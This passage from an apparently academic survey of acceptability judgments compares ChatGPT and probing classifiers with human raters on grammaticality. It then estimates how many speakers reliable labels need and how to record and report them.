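An experiment with a version of ChatGPT from the same month shows how much the result depends on the question. In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) tested the version of 13 February 2023 on the 148 contrasts from *Linguistic Inquiry* that Sprouse and colleagues had tested on people, using the same three tasks. They presented each of the 2,355 sentences or 1,184 pairs in 50 separate sessions, so earlier sentences couldn't influence the answer.

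| Task | ChatGPT and ordinary speakers, correlation | Contrasts where ChatGPT significantly agreed with linguists | Same figure for ordinary speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating against a reference sentence | 0.69 | 73–91% | 86–92% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.72 | 75–95% | 87–93% |

The ranges come from different statistical tests. ChatGPT's lowest figures come from the test that allows for differences between the eight versions of each contrast. They are probably the most trustworthy, because 50 sessions with one model aren't 50 independent speakers. By that measure, ChatGPT agreed with linguists less often than ordinary people did. In a few contrasts (nine in one rating task and seven in the other), ChatGPT on average gave the higher rating to the sentence linguists consider worse.

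In the forced-choice task, ChatGPT picked the linguist's preferred sentence 88% of the time and people picked it 89% of the time. The correlation between them across pairs was only 0.39, which is not very surprising because most pairs had success rates close to 100% for both, leaving little variation to correlate. The statistical estimates also imply that, for a typical pair, ChatGPT made the same choice in practically every session. Qiu and colleagues swapped the order of the sentences in half of the pairs, so a preference for one position can't explain the result.

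Dentella and colleagues got 57% correct answers from ChatGPT that February, not far above guessing. Their sentences were different and may have been harder, but a gap of 31 points suggests that the yes-or-no question itself caused many of the errors. A bias toward answering yes can't affect a choice between two sentences. Qiu and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to act as a linguist and, in the first rating task, gave it six practice sentences, which may have made clearer what they wanted.

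Asking a chat model which of two sentences is more acceptable combines a direct question with a minimal pair. This method doesn't need the model's probabilities, which many companies don't release, and people can do the same task. But the researcher has to balance the order of the sentences, since some models choose mainly by position.

### Reading grammar from inside the model

Research from 2026 uses probes instead of direct questions or string probabilities. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input. If a probe can tell good sentences from bad, that state must contain information that distinguishes them.

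Wang and colleagues trained a probe of this kind, a classifier, on ordinary and damaged English sentences. The table compares it with string probability on standard datasets. The ranges cover six open models, except for Dutch, where they cover four.

| Test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, matched pairs | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, random pairs | 58–62% | 71–79% |
| CoLA, random pairs | 63–69% | 75–82% |
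| BLiMP-NL (Dutch), matched pairs | 75–86% | 69–84% |

The probe's advantage over string probability was largest for random pairs, where differences in meaning distort string probability most. The probe was also more accurate than asking the same models yes-or-no questions with a few solved examples. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so this is another case of direct questions underestimating what a model has learned. In Dutch, string probability did better on matched pairs for all four models, perhaps because the probe was trained only on English.

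Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged a model's internal numbers over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new sentence counts as grammatical if its numbers lie towards the grammatical side. They trained the probe on sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. It did clearly better than a probe trained on shuffled labels on 13% of BLiMP's 67 sets for the smallest model and 94% for the largest.

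They then checked whether the probe was detecting something other than grammaticality. In one experiment they trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that relying on probability would produce wrong answers. Accuracy fell by at most about three points. It fell by only one point on average when the test sentences were implausible. The probe could detect an error at the word where the sentence became ungrammatical, but not at the word before. These controls are good evidence that the models represent something close to grammaticality, separately from how likely or sensible a sentence is.

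However, in the five models with the strongest results, successful probes classified only about two thirds of single English sentences correctly. In small models, comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in a matched pair worked much better than comparing their probe scores. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the model. Li and Kim haven't established how a model separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, or whether the distinction depends on the model's representation of sentence structure.

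Probes don't avoid the problem of human labels either. Li and Kim trained theirs on linguists' judgments. Wang and colleagues trained theirs without acceptability judgments but still scored it by its agreement with CoLA and BLiMP. If a probe rejects a sentence that CoLA labels acceptable but most speakers dislike, it loses a point, just as a classifier or chat model would. On BLiMP's pairs, the best probe agreed with the labels 88% of the time, and individual speakers did so 88.6% of the time. At that level, a further disagreement with the labels is weak evidence that the probe is wrong.

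## How many speakers does a trustworthy label need, and what should be recorded about them?

Seven speakers are enough to confirm a clear contrast if all seven prefer the same sentence, but a subtle contrast may take 100 or more. Giving a single sentence a yes-or-no label can take from five speakers to over a hundred, depending on how much they agree, which researchers can't know before they ask. A dataset should therefore include each speaker's answer and some facts about the speaker, not only the majority verdict.

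### Seven speakers for a clear contrast

Mahowald and colleagues wanted a check that linguists could run in minutes on contrasts that look obvious. The linguist writes seven versions of the contrast with different words, shows each version to a different person who doesn't know the hypothesis, and asks which sentence is better.

How much seven matching answers prove depends on what contrasts are usually like. In their own experiment with 100 published contrasts, most contrasts produced a strong preference for one sentence. Mahowald and colleagues described this pattern with a Beta(0.6, 0.6) distribution, a curve that is highest near 0% and 100%. It serves as the prior, the estimate before anyone has answered, and works like 0.6 of an imaginary vote for each sentence. If *n* speakers all choose the same sentence, the expected share of all speakers who prefer it is

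(*n* + 0.6) / (*n* + 1.2)

For seven speakers this is 7.6/8.2, or about 93%.

| Speakers, all choosing the same sentence | Expected share of all speakers who prefer it | Share is at least this, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 22% |
| 3 | 86% | 53% |
| 5 | 90% | 67% |
| 7 | 93% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 81% |

Agreement among three speakers is just enough to make it likely that most people share their preference, which is useful when a language has few speakers left. To test the rule, Mahowald and colleagues repeatedly drew seven answers at random from their data for each contrast. On average, the seven answers were unanimous for 46 of the 100 contrasts. In the full experiment, an average of 93% of the choices in those contrasts had agreed, and the lowest share for any contrast was 72%.

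If the seven disagree, the linguist may still be right about the contrast, though wrong to expect unanimity. When 90% of all speakers prefer a sentence, a group of seven will split about half the time (1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%). Mahowald and colleagues advise checking which versions caused the disagreement, since a particular word or a missing context may be responsible, and then running a larger experiment. Asking new groups of seven until one agrees would defeat the purpose, because even a preference that only 75% of speakers share produces a unanimous group 13% of the time. Over ten groups, the chance of at least one being unanimous is 76%.

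### A hundred or more for a subtle one

Linzen and Oseki tested contrasts that looked doubtful, so they needed to detect small differences. In Hebrew, the difference between a person's ratings of the two sentences had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on the 7-point scale. The number of speakers needed is roughly

*n* ≈ (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, which corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. By this formula, detecting a difference of 0.55 points requires about 75 people, close to the 76 who took part.

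| True difference in average rating | Speakers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 23 |
| 0.5 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 252 |
| 0.1 | 2,266 |

Detecting a difference in ratings that is half as large takes four times as many speakers. Linzen and Oseki doubt that differences far below half a point should matter to a theory. If such small differences did matter, a linguist could assert one from introspection, while a critic would have to test thousands of people to dispute it.

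Linzen and Oseki also repeated their analysis with only 20 of their participants in each language. With 20 speakers, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 1.1 points. The number of doubtful Hebrew contrasts that replicated fell from seven to four, and the number of Japanese ones from ten to seven. One Japanese contrast, between two case endings, was significantly reversed, with the "unacceptable" sentence rated 1.5 points higher. Among all 98 participants, it was rated only 0.21 points higher, which was not significant. A small sample misses many real differences and tends to overestimate the ones it finds. Linzen and Oseki conclude that contrasts like these need perhaps 100 participants, or fewer if each person judges several versions or sees both sentences together. Almeida and Sprouse (2017), in *Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments*,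 point out that researchers had long neglected such missed differences and focused on false positives.

Langsford and colleagues arrived at a similar number. The reliability of their scores levelled off at about 100 participants. Each person judged only some of the 300 sentences, so this meant about 13 ratings per sentence. Forced choices between the two sentences of a published pair needed fewer people, but in small samples they sometimes showed a significant preference for one sentence in the first test and for the other in the second. Langsford and colleagues recommend testing several versions of each contrast to guard against such reversals.

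### How many for a yes-or-no label?

Neither calculation applies directly to a dataset like CoLA, because both concern the difference between two sentences. Speakers preferred the Japanese question "Who bought what why?" to its counterpart but disliked both. For a single sentence, what matters is how likely a panel's majority is to match the majority of all speakers:

| Speakers who share the majority view | Panel of 5 | Panel of 7 | Panel of 25 | Panel of 101 |
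|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 84% | 87% | 98% | over 99% |
| 60% | 68% | 71% | 85% | 98% |

Five speakers are enough to label a sentence like "They can sing". For a sentence that 60% of speakers accept, a label based on 25 speakers will be wrong about one time in seven. A label based on 100 would usually be right, but it would not show that 40% of speakers disagree. The share of speakers who accept such a sentence is more informative than a label, and 100 speakers are enough to estimate it to within about ten percentage points.

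### What to keep besides the verdict

A dataset should first record which speaker gave each answer, using a code instead of a name. *Human acceptability judgements for extractive sentence compression* (2019) studies yes-or-no judgments of shortened sentences, and its statistical model includes each rater's identity to correct for differences in strictness. Researchers can't make that correction later if a dataset keeps only totals.

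Recording who gave each rating also makes it possible to check whether a result depends on a few people. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of emojis that language models chose for sentences, differences between the three raters accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings and differences between the models for 0.7%. Removing one rater could change which model came first. More sentences would not have helped, because a strict rater is strict on all of them. The study calculates that a reliable comparison would take 27 raters. Acceptability studies probably need fewer raters, since converting ratings to z-scores removes much of the difference in strictness. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a similar problem in a toxicity dataset, where the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis took account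 of raters' behaviour across items.

A study should show some sentences to the same speaker more than once, because a split vote alone can't distinguish two dialects from individual speakers who vary in their answers. In an exchange with Gibson, the linguist Richard Hudson imagined asking 50 people for the past tense of "bid" and getting 20 votes for "bidded" and 30 for "bid". Gibson replied that every speaker might say "bidded" two fifths of the time. If so, only 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% would give the same answer when asked again, whereas with two dialects nearly everyone would. Gibson added that participants shouldn't notice the repetition.

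Facts about the speaker help to explain the disagreements that remain. The most useful are:

- where the speaker grew up, which dialect and other languages they speak, and their age, since judgments may change between generations
- years of education, and a score on a short reading measure such as the author-recognition test
- whether they have studied linguistics, and whether they practised on the dataset's own labels

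Each sentence's position in the session is also worth recording, because ratings of middling sentences rise with repetition. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of papers on language technology, checks whether they report more basic facts, such as how many people judged each item and how many items each person judged.

Recording a speaker's dialect takes little effort, but comparing dialects requires more speakers. If half the speakers of one dialect accept a sentence and 80% of another's do, detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 36 speakers of each. By contrast, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that 20 raters per item are enough for a reasonable estimate of whether disagreement is related to the raters' groups, though its data are not acceptability judgments.

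### Who already keeps individual answers?

Mahowald and colleagues put the data for their 100 contrasts online, so others can see how much participants and versions of a contrast vary. Sprouse and colleagues' data are also available. Both datasets come from experiments on contrasts, however, and the individual answers for CoLA cover only 200 sentences.

Researchers who value disagreement between raters sometimes still discard it. In *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models*, Kodali, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 16,642 sentences that mix Hindi and English, each rated from 1 to 5 by three students. They call differences between raters valuable, and note that judgments of mixed sentences depend on exposure to such mixing, proficiency, age and social status. But they excluded from their analysis every sentence whose highest and lowest ratings were three or more points apart,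 about 13% of the dataset. This raised their measure of agreement from 0.66 to 0.79 for machine-generated sentences and from 0.75 to 0.85 for social media posts. They say that choosing sentences with high agreement helps to make the dataset representative, but they also say that judgments vary by region, and removing disagreements makes the dataset less representative of that variation.

### Does every judgment need an experiment?

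Gibson and Fedorenko recommend quantitative evidence for every empirical claim. They imagine a paper with 50 judgments, of which 45 are correct. A reader who doesn't know which five are wrong faces 2,118,760 possible theories, one for each way of choosing the five. Gibson and Fedorenko concede that some quantitative evidence in every paper would already be a vast improvement, and that the most important observations need the best evidence.

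Linzen and Oseki consider it a waste to test judgments that any native speaker can see are right, such as the judgment that "The bear snuffleds" is unacceptable, especially in languages with few available participants. They would run experiments only where linguists disagree, and they propose an online database where linguists can comment and vote on published judgments. They call the seven-speaker check a reasonable middle ground.

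The figure of two million theories overstates the problem because the 50 judgments aren't equally doubtful. If a native linguist could pick out ten judgments that included all five errors, 252 possibilities would remain. For linguistic theory, then, following Linzen and Oseki seems the better use of effort. But good language models get most of the obvious sentences in a test set right, so their remaining errors are concentrated among sentences whose labels may be wrong. Researchers testing models therefore need to know which labels are doubtful, and the Hebrew and Japanese results showed that one linguist's suspicion is too rough a guide.

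Collecting judgments costs a modest amount. Mahowald and colleagues suggest paying about 5 cents per judgment. Participants working at the pace of Langsford and colleagues' four groups would earn about $8 to $15 an hour.

| Plan | Judgments | Payments to speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 speakers for each of CoLA's 10,657 sentences | 74,599 | $3,730 |
| The same, then 18 more wherever the first 7 disagree (assumed to be half the sentences) | about 170,500 | $8,530 |
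| 25 speakers for every sentence | 266,425 | $13,321 |
| 25 speakers for a test set of 1,000 sentences | 25,000 | $1,250 |

The second plan saves money but lets a few disputed sentences through, because a sentence that 70% of speakers accept will get seven yes votes out of seven about 8% of the time. The last plan is probably the best value, since errors in a test set distort every model's score. For languages with few speakers, finding 25 people is a bigger concern than the money.

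### How to report a model's result

Suppose researchers have 25 speakers judge each of 1,000 sentences. They call a sentence undisputed if at least 90% of the speakers agree about it, and find 700 undisputed sentences and 300 disputed ones. Another 20 people then judge 200 sentences each to provide the human baseline. These have to be new people, because speakers who helped to select the undisputed sentences would agree with them too well. With invented scores for two models, the report could look like this:

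| | Model A | Model B | Average of the 20 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority, undisputed sentences | 97% | 93% | 96% |
| Agreement with the majority, disputed sentences | 71% | 80% | 68% |
| Agreement with the majority, all sentences | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| Speakers who score lower than the model on undisputed sentences | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 | – |

The two models have the same overall score, but Model B gets 49 undisputed sentences wrong and Model A only 21. Model B also does worse on the undisputed sentences than nearly every speaker, which is good evidence that it lacks some grammatical knowledge. Its higher score on the disputed sentences doesn't make up for this, because a model that differs from the majority on those sentences may still give the same judgments as many speakers.

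Each group of sentences must be large enough to support such comparisons. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for comparing language models with human raters, recommends at least 100 items. With 100 disputed sentences, a score of 71% has a margin of error of about nine points. With 300, the margin is about five points.

For the disputed sentences, researchers can also compare the probability a model gives to "yes" with the share of speakers who said yes. A sample of 25 people gives only a rough estimate, so if 70% of all speakers accept a sentence, even a perfect prediction would miss the measured share by about seven points on average. If researchers record the speakers' dialects, they can score the model against each group separately, so that accepting "She tall" counts as correct when the model is compared with people who say it.
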